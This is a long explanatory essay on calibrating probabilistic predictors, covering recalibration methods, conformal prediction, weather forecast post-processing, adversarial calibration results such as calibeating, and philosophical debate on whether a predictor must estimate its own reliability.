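A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose a yes-or-no network is right only 90% of the time when it outputs 98.2%, which corresponds to a score of 4. A temperature of 1.82 corrects this. It also turns an output of 88.1% into 75%, even if the record contains no cases near 88%. The second correction comes entirely from the assumed shape, so it requires less data but could be wrong.

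Neither formula can repair C, so C needs the table. A stated 100% corresponds to an infinite score, which stays infinite when divided by any temperature.

Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text classifiers without changing the trained networks. One classifier, a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Histogram binning, fitted to 5,000 photographs kept out of training, reduced the error to 2.7%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced it to 1.3%. A more flexible formula with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted those photographs and raised the error to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also left the network's accuracy unchanged, because it never changes which answer has the highest probability.

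Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape, requiring only that a higher output never receive a lower corrected probability. For example, a forecaster might say 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, with the event happening 50%, 80%, 70% and 90% of the time. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the corrected probabilities are 50%, 75%, 75% and 90%. With enough data, isotonic regression can undo any distortion that preserves the order of the outputs. If an oracle reported the square of every probability, the method could recover the originals without anyone knowing about the squaring.

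### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of a corrected probability, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier and a tolerated error rate α, it works as follows:

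1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

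With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new case will contain every answer to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. When no two scores tie, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This approach requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a new case as having "no special status" among the old ones.

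The set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the threshold. If we sort the new score with the 99 old ones, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It is no higher than the 90th smallest old score if it lands in one of the first 90 places, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and the rounding in step 3 ensures that this is at least 1 − α.

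This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's quality, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible classifier. But the sets may then be useless, like forecaster A's forecast of 50% every day. If the scores are random noise and there are ten possible answers, each set will contain about nine of them.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of old cases someone might have collected. With any one set of 500, the true coverage (the share of cases in which the output contains the truth) typically differs from 90% by a percentage point or so. Keeping it within three points 95% of the time takes about as many cases as the clerk needs for C. Rudner and Toner (2024) also warn in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that the cases a system meets in use often differ from those it was tested on.

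### Weather forecasts since the 1960s

Weather forecasting is the oldest large-scale use of outside correction. A numerical weather model uses physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop from its measured state. A single run might give 12 millimetres of rain in Frankfurt on Thursday, with no indication of how often such forecasts are right. To get a probability, meteorologists compare the model's past outputs with the weather that followed.

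The US National Weather Service once had forecasters like forecaster C. According to Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, the service's central forecasters gave local offices only 0% or 100% as the chance of rain 12 to 24 hours ahead. They began using intermediate values in April 1969. In January 1972 the service replaced their rain guidance with probabilities from a statistical method called model output statistics.

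Dallavalle (2020) explains the method in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*. Its basic equation is

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_kX_k

The X's are mostly outputs of the weather model, and in the past record Y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. The developers chose the coefficients that gave the smallest average squared error, so the equation approximates how often it rained when the model gave similar outputs, though it can also give probabilities below 0% or above 100%. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, who invented the method, noted that it "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model". If the model predicts rain too often, the equation lowers the probabilities to compensate, without anyone having to find the fault in the model's physics.

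Like the clerk, the developers had too little data. They wanted a separate rain equation for each weather station but had to pool all the stations and fit one equation for each forecast period. For wind, they considered about 200 cases per station enough. Hamill (2017) described the same problem with rain forecasts in the current US system, the National Blend of Models, and expected 60 days of data to be too few for any single point on the map without data from other points.

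Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* that correcting a model's forecasts still helps users, however sophisticated the model is. Weather services usually estimate uncertainty by running a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an "ensemble" of forecasts. But most AI weather models give a single forecast with no uncertainty estimate, according to *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026). In *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) added uncertainty estimates from outside to one of these models, Pangu-Weather, either by varying its starting conditions or by learning from its past errors. Over Europe, the resulting probabilities beat those of the leading physical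 ensemble for up to five days ahead.

### EasyUQ in numbers

In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) tested how well uncertainty can be estimated from only a record of a model's past outputs and the actual outcomes. For a temperature forecast, EasyUQ applies isotonic regression to this record to estimate, for each possible temperature, the chance that the actual temperature will be no higher. Together these chances form a full probability distribution. The method needs no access to the model or its input data.

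Walz and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to forecasts from 2010 to 2016, separately for each of 2,048 points around the world, and tested it on 2017 and 2018. They measured the results with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over all temperature thresholds, so lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the size of the error in degrees.

| Forecast of air temperature three days ahead | Score as issued | Score after EasyUQ |
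|---|---|---|
| Average for the time of year | 2.904 | 2.038 |
| Early neural network | 2.365 | 1.671 |
| One run of the leading physical model | 0.998 | 0.736 |
| Ensemble of 51 runs | 0.696 | not tested |

EasyUQ closed most of the gap between the single run and the ensemble, which typically takes 10 to 15 times as much computing power. For rain at Frankfurt airport one day ahead, the corrected single run scored 0.732 and the ensemble 0.752 (lower is better), though the ensemble was better from three days on. This comparison favours EasyUQ, because the ensemble forecasts rain for a whole grid square and had no correction for the local station.

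This score rewards both calibration and resolution. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues checked calibration directly in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026). They studied GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, three recent ensemble models that use AI for all or part of the forecast. A calibrated model's 90% ranges would contain the actual temperature or rainfall 90% of the time. All three models were miscalibrated, usually because their ranges were too narrow.

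Asch and colleagues corrected the ranges given by temperature and rain forecasts with a procedure that widens the range by 0.9 of a step after each miss and narrows it by 0.1 of a step after each hit. The two changes balance when one forecast in ten misses, and the procedure doesn't require the data to be exchangeable. Within days, average coverage was within a percentage point of the target. But the guarantee applies to all days taken together, not to extreme days separately. On days with unusually high temperatures or heavy rain, coverage improved on average but still fell short of the target, especially for rain.

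These results are also evidence against relying on training alone, because AIFS-ENS was trained on a loss based on the same strictly proper score that Walz and colleagues used. The correction hardly changed that score, which may explain why training had not removed the errors. Miscalibration often has only a small effect on a score. An error of five percentage points, for example, worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average.

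### What a correction cannot add

In the EasyUQ results, the corrected average for the time of year still scores about twice as badly as the uncorrected physical model. Like forecaster A's 50%, the average has too little resolution, and correcting it cannot add any.

The clerk has the same problem with C. Of every ten days when C says 100%, about one stays dry, so the clerk publishes 90% for all ten. The table doesn't show which day will be dry. A correction can even lower resolution if it merges forecast probabilities that had different observed frequencies. Platt scaling with a positive slope, temperature scaling on yes-or-no questions and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two cases. If a predictor gives 95% to a false statement and 60% to a true one, the false one will still get at least as high a probability after the correction.

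*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses this limit. Before comparing the models' scores, it applies EasyUQ, fitted on the test period itself, to each model's forecasts. Any remaining difference between the models then cannot come from faults that rewriting the forecasts this way would fix.

A corrected number can also be right on average but wrong for every group of cases. Suppose that C's "100%" is right 98% of the time in summer and 82% of the time in winter, and that C says it equally often in both. The clerk's 90% is calibrated over the year but too low in summer and too high in winter. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple conformal method above similarly tends to give too little coverage for hard groups of cases and too much for easy ones. A clerk who also recorded the season could publish 98% and 82%, which would improve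 the Brier score on those days from 0.090 to 0.084, but the improvement would come from the calendar rather than from C.

Weather services routinely use a separate module to calibrate forecasts from a model's past outputs. The early rain equations used many model outputs and were separate for summer and winter, so they could rank days differently from any single output. A module with enough information about each case becomes a second predictor that predicts the first one's mistakes. Researchers now train such modules, called correctness models, for language models.

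All of these methods also need a record of what happened. The National Blend of Models corrects wind forecasts by matching the distribution of past forecasts to that of past winds. In an example from NOAA (2026), the agency that runs the US weather service, this changes a forecast of 11.2 metres per second to 12.47. NOAA gives the chance of rain and snow accumulation as examples of forecasts with no good record to compare with. For such forecasts, forecasters and researchers use their judgement to decide how much weight each model gets.

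### Whether the module is part of the predictor

A critic can accept all this and deny that it answers the question. The office that employs C and the clerk publishes 90% because it estimates that C is right nine times in ten. The office therefore does model its own reliability, but the clerk holds the model instead of C. A commenter under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* made a similar objection to Byrnes's design, though about learning in general. The commenter wrote that if a system learns only when something outside reprograms it, "you just pass the buck" to that outside thing.

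The boundary between a predictor and an outside module can be arbitrary. Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling by adding one multiplication by 1/T just before the network's final step. An engineer could save that number in the same file as the network or in a separate one, and the outputs would be identical. It would be odd for that choice to determine whether the predictor has a model of its own reliability.

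Byrnes replied to the commenter that a self-unaware system could still do many kinds of optimization, and that the only thing it couldn't do was choose real-world actions for their expected consequences. That does not settle where a reliability estimate belongs. Elsewhere in the comments, in answer to a different worry, he distinguished the engineer and the code that searches for a good world-model from the world-model that the code finds. He worried only about the world-model, which is far harder to understand than the code. One can defend the recalibrator in the same way, because it moves the reliability estimate to a place where people can inspect it. Anyone can read a temperature of 1.82, check it against the record and change it without retraining the network. The multiplication also leaves every earlier step of the network's computation unchanged, so it gives the world-model no new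 information about itself.

The critic is right that someone or something has to hold a reliability estimate. The second view is only that the estimate can stay outside the predictor, which is compatible with the critic's point. Its location doesn't matter to someone who just wants calibrated probabilities, but it matters a great deal for a self-unaware oracle, because that design restricts the world-model and not the records that people keep outside it.

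This defence is weaker when the module is hard to inspect. Vannitsem and colleagues report that many recent methods for correcting forecasts use machine learning, that many people regard them as black boxes, and that deep neural networks in particular can give unexpected results. A two-entry table is easy to check but can only correct C's average error. A module that could pick out C's dry days would need much more information about the weather, and might be as hard to understand as the predictor it corrects.

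## How a forecaster who knows nothing can be calibrated

The clerk's corrections assume that C will keep making the same mistakes, and the coin forecaster is calibrated only with the right prior. Statisticians and game theorists have studied forecasting without such assumptions, where the weather may follow any pattern or none. They found that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run by choosing some forecasts at random and finding out after each forecast whether it rained.

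### An adversary who controls the weather

The random choice matters because an adversary who controls the weather and hears each forecast first could otherwise ruin the forecaster's calibration. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every day with a forecast of 30% is then wet, so that forecast is off by 70 points, and every day with a forecast of 60% is dry, so that one is off by 60. Every forecast is off by at least 50 points, so the expected calibration error is at least 0.5 if each stated probability has its own bin. Oakes and Dawid both used examples of this kind in 1985.

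If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that turns past weather into a single number, the adversary can apply the same rule and doesn't need to hear the forecast. Knowing the adversary's plan doesn't help the forecaster, because the adversary chooses weather that contradicts whatever number the forecaster announces. Dawid's coherent forecaster also fails to be calibrated in this weather, despite being certain of success.

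The result depends partly on how strictly one defines calibration. Suppose the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50%, and it rains on all the 49.9% days and none of the 50% days. Both forecasts are off by about 50 points, but anyone who counted them together would find rain on half of the days and call the forecaster calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, prove that under a definition that groups nearby forecasts with no sharp cutoff between groups, a rule that uses no randomness can be calibrated on every sequence of weather, even if the adversary hears each forecast before choosing the weather.

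### Forecasts drawn at random

Under the strict definition, the forecaster has to hide something from the adversary, and Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that hiding the result of a random draw is enough. Each morning the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible forecast, say 40% to announcing 25% and 60% to announcing 50%, and then draws one at random. The adversary may know the procedure, the whole history and these probabilities, but has to choose the weather before seeing the draw. The forecaster can then bring the expected calibration error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the adversary does.

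*Calibration*, a later review by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that reverses the order of play. Suppose the adversary had to write down a complete strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices, and show it to the forecaster. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Over enough days, these forecasts would be calibrated to within the rounding, for the same reason that a Bayesian's forecasts are calibrated when the prior is right. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first, as long as both can randomise. So if the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the adversary, there must be one randomised strategy that is good against all of them.

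This proof doesn't give the strategy itself. Later researchers found explicit strategies, and the simplest is short enough for a person to carry out with paper and dice.

### Ten counters

In Foster and Hart's procedure, the forecaster picks from evenly spaced values. With five values, these are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. For each value it keeps two counters, one for the number of days on which it announced that value and one for how many of those days were wet. From these it computes a stored error, the frequency of rain minus the value. If it has rained on three of the four days with a forecast of 50%, the stored error at 50% is +0.25. Each day it does the following:

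1. If any value has a stored error of zero, announce that value. Values it has never used count as zero.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest value with a negative error. The value just below it must have a positive error. Such a pair always exists, because the error at 0% cannot be negative and the error at 100% cannot be positive.
3. Choose between the two at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.
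4. When the weather is known, update the counters for the announced value.

Suppose the forecaster starts by trying the five values in order, and the adversary again makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. After five days the stored errors are +1, +0.75, −0.5, −0.75 and −1. From then on the forecaster chooses between 25% and 50%, and the next few days might go like this:

| Day | Stored error at 25% | Stored error at 50% | Chance of announcing 25% | Announced | Weather |
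|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +0.75 | −0.50 | 40% | 50% | rain |
| 7 | +0.75 | 0 | 0% | 50% | dry |
| 8 | +0.75 | −0.17 | 18% | 25% | dry |
| 9 | +0.25 | −0.17 | 40% | 50% | rain |

On day 7 the adversary could be sure what the forecast would be and made it miss. This did little harm because the record for 50% forecasts was exactly right that morning, and each day affects a record less as the record grows.

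On the other days the adversary has no good move. A new miss, the outcome minus the forecast, improves the record if its sign is opposite to that of the stored error. If it rains on day 6, an announcement of 25% adds to a positive error, while an announcement of 50% offsets a negative one. If it stays dry, both effects are reversed. Multiplying the stored error by the new miss and averaging over the random choice gives

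rain: 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

dry: −0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075

The adversary's decision does not affect this average. The 0.075 remains only because the two forecasts are 25 points apart, and it shrinks as they get closer together.

The full proof follows the sum of n·e² over all the values, where n is the number of times the forecaster has announced a value and e is its stored error. If the forecaster announces a value c with error e and the outcome is Y, the sum changes by

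2e(Y − c) − e² + (e − (Y − c))²/n

where n now includes the new day. The last term matters little, because its total grows only as the logarithm of the number of days. With N steps between 0% and 100%, the random choice makes the average of 2e(Y − c) equal to the average of |e|/N. Since |e|/N − e² can never exceed 1/(4N²), the sum grows by at most about 1/(4N²) a day. The average squared error is therefore at most 1/(4N²) in the long run, and the average error at most 1/(2N). This is 12.5 points for the five values above and half a point for forecasts in whole percentages. No procedure limited to the same values can guarantee less, because the true chance of rain might lie halfway between two of them.

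Foster and Hart say "forecasting" is the wrong word for this procedure because it doesn't predict rain, and they suggest "backcasting" instead. The procedure chooses today's forecast based on how it will affect the record of past forecasts.

The guarantee takes effect slowly. After t days, the expected average squared error is at most 1/(4N²) + (N + 1)(ln t + 1)/t. For eleven values and ten years of daily forecasts, this limit is 0.030, which allows an average error of 17 points, though ordinary weather is unlikely to be as bad as the worst case. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, for a fixed tolerance, no randomised forecaster can guarantee that the error beyond that tolerance shrinks faster than 1/√t. Cutting this excess to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many days.

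They also avoided both the delay and the random draws by having the forecaster announce a range, such as 25% to 35%, which the judge counts as 35% if it rains and 25% if it doesn't. With ranges of ten points and a tolerance of five, the excess error after t days is at most 10/t, or one percentage point after 1,000 days, even if the adversary hears the range first. This rule favors the forecaster, but most people would find a range this narrow as useful as a single number.

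### Calibeating

A forecaster who switched to the ten counters would have to ignore everything they knew about the weather. Forecaster C, who sorts wet days from dry ones well, would lose that resolution. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without giving up such expertise, and found a simple rule that does almost exactly this. Whenever C gives a forecast, the clerk publishes the frequency of rain on all *earlier* days when C gave the same one.

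This is the lookup table from before, except that the clerk updates it daily and begins without a record. The new part is the guarantee, which holds for any weather and any original forecaster, even if the two conspire against the clerk:

new Brier score ≤ old Brier score − old reliability term + k(ln t + 1)/t

Here k is the number of different forecasts the original forecaster uses and t is the number of days. So in the long run, the clerk scores at least as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster with C's resolution. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, because the clerk beats C by C's calibration error.

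C uses two forecasts and has a reliability term of 0.01. The extra term falls below 0.01 after about 1,690 days, so it may take more than four and a half years before the clerk is guaranteed a better score than C's. If the clerk adds one imaginary half-wet day to the record of each forecast, the extra term falls to a quarter of its size, and the wait is less than a year. Foster and Hart also prove that no method can guarantee an extra term that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

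The guarantee compares the clerk with the best *fixed* correction chosen in hindsight. Suppose C's "100%" is right every time for five years and then eight times in ten for the next five. The best fixed correction is 90%, and the clerk will do about as well as someone who published 90% throughout. A clerk who noticed the change could do better, but the theorem doesn't require the rule to detect it.

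The clerk's own forecasts may also be miscalibrated, because a running average changes almost every day and the clerk may rarely publish the same number twice. To fix this, the clerk can run a separate set of random-choice counters for each of C's forecasts. The published numbers are then calibrated to within the spacing of the allowed values, and they still calibeat C. The guarantee is slower, since k in the formula becomes 22 instead of 2 with eleven allowed values, and rounding adds a small error.

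These results use the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether they hold for other proper losses. Calibration carries over to every bounded proper loss, but calibeating doesn't always, because which of two ways of sorting the days is better can depend on the loss. However, the clerk's simple rule calibeats under every proper loss whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, and the version with separate counters does so under every bounded proper loss.

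### Calibration as evidence of competence

If ten counters are enough for calibration, a good calibration record reveals little about what a forecaster knows. Foster and Vohra conclude that a calibration test cannot distinguish someone with no knowledge of meteorology from someone who knows the true chance of rain every day. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that stating the true chances does not always give the best calibration score, so an informed forecaster can have an incentive to misreport.

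A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass many stricter tests. A judge could check calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days after rain, for example, but Foster and Vohra describe a procedure that eventually passes every such check that a computer could carry out. They also present a theorem by Sandroni about any test that ends after a fixed number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who states the true chances. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with the same high probability, whatever the weather does. The proof again reverses the order of play. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2018) describes computable strategies that do something similar for a wide class of tests.

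A forecaster who passes many checks has still learned something by the end. If wet and dry days alternate, passing a check on the days after rain requires forecasting a chance of rain near 0% on those days. The forecaster began with no knowledge of this pattern but has learned to predict it. More demanding checks therefore do measure knowledge, but the forecaster may have gained it while forecasting.

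Foster and Hart recommend identifying expertise with the Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. The score is informative when it compares two forecasters on the same days. B beats A because B can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability A could not have gained by balancing past errors. A fixed pass mark would not work, because in a city where rain is as random as a coin toss, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25.

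The same reasoning applies to well-known calibration records. By June 2019 the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had given about a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% happened. Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration should not surprise us when it is so easy to achieve, but they don't suggest that such forecasters deliberately offset their past errors.

A bad calibration record is more informative than a good one. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists assigned a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists assigned 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. These findings do not contradict the theorems, which require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Forecasters who wait ten years for an outcome get few chances to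 offset their earlier errors.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if forecasts are calibrated, no user could have done better in the long run by reading them differently, for example by treating every 70% as 50%. This holds even if the forecaster knows nothing, but users may then get no more from the forecasts than from the city's average rainfall.

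### Whether the counters are a reliability estimate

The ten counters are inside the forecaster, describe its past forecasts and affect what it announces next, which is a reason to call them a minimal reliability estimate. The procedure also needs this record of its own forecasts. If someone reset the counters every night, every stored error would be zero in the morning. A forecaster that always chose the lowest value with zero stored error would then announce 0% every day, and the adversary could make it rain every day. Another forecaster's counters would not work either, because new misses have to offset earlier errors in the same record.

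But a reliability estimate should indicate how likely the next output is to be right, and the procedure does not use the counters for this. By the morning of day 6, it had never rained after a forecast of 50%. A recalibrator would therefore replace 50% with a lower number. The procedure instead announces 50% again with 60% probability, because a wet day would bring that record back into balance. The proof does not require the next day to resemble earlier days with the same forecast, and the adversary can ensure that it doesn't.

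In calibeating, the stored frequencies are closer to a reliability estimate. The clerk publishes them as if they were estimates of the chance of rain today. The guarantee holds even if they are poor estimates on any particular day, because it only compares the clerk's forecasts with the best fixed correction over the whole period.

Neither procedure needs a self-model. Someone in another office could keep the counters on paper, and the calculation would not have to represent who made the forecasts. One can still call the counters a model of the forecaster's own reliability and maintain that calibration requires such a model, but that model would be ten whole numbers that may not indicate whether tomorrow's forecast is any good.

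## The view that a predictor must estimate its own competence

On the third view, a predictor must estimate how likely its next answer is to be right and adjust its probabilities accordingly. Ten counters that balance past errors cannot replace that estimate. The three main arguments for this view start from a pilot with reason to doubt her own arithmetic, mathematical questions that a predictor has no time to work out, and people's ability to notice their own mistakes.

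### A pilot at 10,500 feet

A pilot recalculates her fuel mid-flight and concludes that she has more than enough to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one in her plan. Then she sees that the altimeter reads 10,500 feet. At that height pilots can develop hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement and that they rarely notice at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* takes this case from the philosopher David Christensen. The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence, which the encyclopedia's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidence.

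Proponents of this view argue that the altimeter reading should make the pilot less confident that she can reach the airport, even if her fuel calculation happens to be correct. The reading is not evidence about the fuel, so it can only affect her confidence through an estimate of how reliable her calculations are at this altitude. They conclude that a predictor without such an estimate will be overconfident whenever something impairs it.

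Many philosophers who accept this reasoning are calibrationists. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield, 2015) defines calibrationism as the view that people's confidence should match their expected reliability. Roger White compared people to thermometers, whose readings we trust only as far as we think the instrument is reliable.

Sherrilyn Roush turned the idea into an exact rule. It uses a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability y that a claim q is true when a person has confidence x in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the rule is

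P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

P is the person's own confidence and PR is the objective probability. Suppose the pilot is 99% confident that she has enough fuel, but pilots with this confidence at this height had enough on only 70% of flights. Her confidence should then fall to 70%. The rule can also raise confidence. If the things she was 70% confident of tended to be true 90% of the time, she should move up to 90%.

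Roush derives the rule by assuming that people's confidence should obey the laws of probability and match what they take the objective probability of an event to be. Without the separate function PR, the pilot's doubt is hard to express. If she is 99% confident of having enough fuel, and certain that this is her confidence, the laws of probability allow only a 1% chance that she is highly confident and wrong. Dawid's coherent forecaster, who has to expect to be calibrated, is in much the same position. Roush's rule avoids a contradiction because the pilot can be slightly unsure of her own confidence or of the curve. If she were certain of both, the rule would require her to be both 99% and 70% confident of the same thing.

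### Objections to calibrationism

Part of the dispute is about how much credit people should get for reasoning well. In an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, Anton and Ana have the same evidence, which supports a claim q. Anton concludes q, but Ana mistakenly concludes not-q. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If they simply adopt this figure, Anton will be 60% confident of q and Ana will be 60% confident of not-q, as though they had reasoned equally well. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both should be 60% confident of q, because that is what the evidence supports. But Ana cannot follow this advice without knowing that she has misread the evidence. Schoenfield argues that calibrationism has two versions and that choosing between them is a dilemma.

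Anyone who only wants calibrated probabilities can accept the simpler version. If many people in this condition say they are 60% confident of their conclusions, about 60% of those conclusions will be true. But the probabilities lose resolution, because Anton's correct conclusion and Ana's wrong one get the same probability.

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that the view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose planes have enough fuel for the extra fifty miles on 950 of 1,000 flights, and pilots short of oxygen reach the right verdict 60% of the time, whether or not there is enough fuel. They will correctly conclude "enough" on 570 flights and wrongly on 20, so that verdict is right 97% of the time. They will correctly conclude "not enough" on 30 flights and wrongly on 380, so that verdict is right only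 7% of the time. The overall figure of 60% is badly wrong for both verdicts. Roush's rule handles this example if the calibration curve comes from flights like these, because the rule uses the frequency of enough fuel *given* the pilot's confidence. It would go wrong if the curve came from flights on which planes usually carried less fuel.

Other critics deny that the pilot should change her mind if her sum is correct. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates argue that a rule of reasoning still applies to people who have evidence that they broke it. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) shows that the usual way of justifying rational requirements, by their effect on the accuracy of beliefs, supports ignoring higher-order evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any fully general rule could settle such cases. She argues that the pilot, who has to respond rationally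 to evidence that she isn't responding rationally, is subject to conflicting rules, and that any general rule for choosing between them leads to paradoxes.

However, ignoring the altimeter has strange consequences. Horowitz points out that a pilot who still believes she has enough fuel, while doubting that her evidence supports this, would have to think she had reached the truth by luck. If she did this often, she could count each belief as a success because she was confident of it, then cite her excellent record as proof of her reliability without ever checking a fuel tank. A track record is useful only if its outcomes are determined independently of the predictor's own confidence. The debate continues, and the book *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends a revised calibrationism that discounts evidence.

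### The controller on the ground

Even if calibrationists are right about the pilot, it doesn't follow that she has to make the correction herself. A controller on the ground who has a record of such reports from pilots at that height can replace her 99% with 70%, just as the clerk corrects forecaster C. In Roush's formula, the inner P then stands for the pilot's confidence and the outer P for the controller's. This also removes the threat of contradiction, because the two numbers belong to different people.

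Christensen's own account of the case supports this reply, since he notes that such doubts are specific to a person. Someone on the ground who did the same sum from the same instrument readings would have no reason to doubt their result, even if the pilot might be short of oxygen. The altimeter reading matters only to people who rely on the pilot's arithmetic, and the pilot is just one of them. She may also be the least able to make the correction, since hypoxia could spoil that calculation too.

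The argument does show that someone who relies on a possibly impaired predictor needs an estimate of its reliability. If the pilot is out of radio contact, only she can supply one. If the record leaves out the altitude, the controller's correction will average over safe and dangerous flights. These are good practical reasons for a predictor to monitor its own condition, but they don't make self-monitoring necessary for calibration.

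### Whether a 100-digit number is prime

The second argument concerns questions whose answers don't depend on chance. A particular 100-digit number, for example, is either prime or not. If a predictor gives it a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, that probability seems to describe the predictor's lack of time or method to find the answer, since nothing about the number is random. So a predictor that gives sensible probabilities to such questions seems to need an estimate of its own limits.

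Standard probability theory makes the problem worse. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a claim can't be less probable than one it follows from, and that a mathematical truth follows from anything, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who gives the 100-digit number a probability between 0 and 1 falls short of this ideal because their computation is limited.

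But the 1 in 230 comes from mathematics. Among numbers close to N, about one in ln N is prime, and the natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰ is about 230. Some quick checks give better probabilities:

- If the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, the chance is about 1 in 92. With any other last digit it is zero.
- If its digits also don't add up to a multiple of 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 61.

A predictor that applies these rules to 100-digit numbers drawn at random will be calibrated, and each check improves resolution. The probabilities are all frequencies among whole numbers. The predictor's limits determine which checks it runs, since a laptop with a good algorithm would answer 0 or 1 in a fraction of a second. But the predictor doesn't have to represent those limits, just as the coin forecaster can give 0.8 without representing a better-informed forecaster.

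### Probabilities as market prices

Most mathematical questions don't come with a formula like the one for primes. Garrabrant and colleagues found a procedure, called logical induction, that learns suitable frequencies by itself.

Every day, the procedure sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. Each trader's daily running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with what the prover has proved so far. A logical inductor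 is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem prover had proved the statement, every share would be worth a dollar, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day without limit, so the price can't stay there.

To find prices that no trader can exploit, the procedure works through a list of all possible traders. It gives each a limited budget and combines their orders as if they came from one large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list. Then it looks for prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because traders' orders have to change gradually with the price. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

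In a series of statements that particular digits of π are 7, with positions too far along for any trader to calculate the digits in time, about one statement in ten will be true. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and earn an average of 5 cents on each. The prices therefore approach 10 cents, provided that traders cannot find a pattern in the digits. Prices for the statements about primes instead approach $0 or $1, because fast primality tests would let traders profit from a price of 1 in 230.

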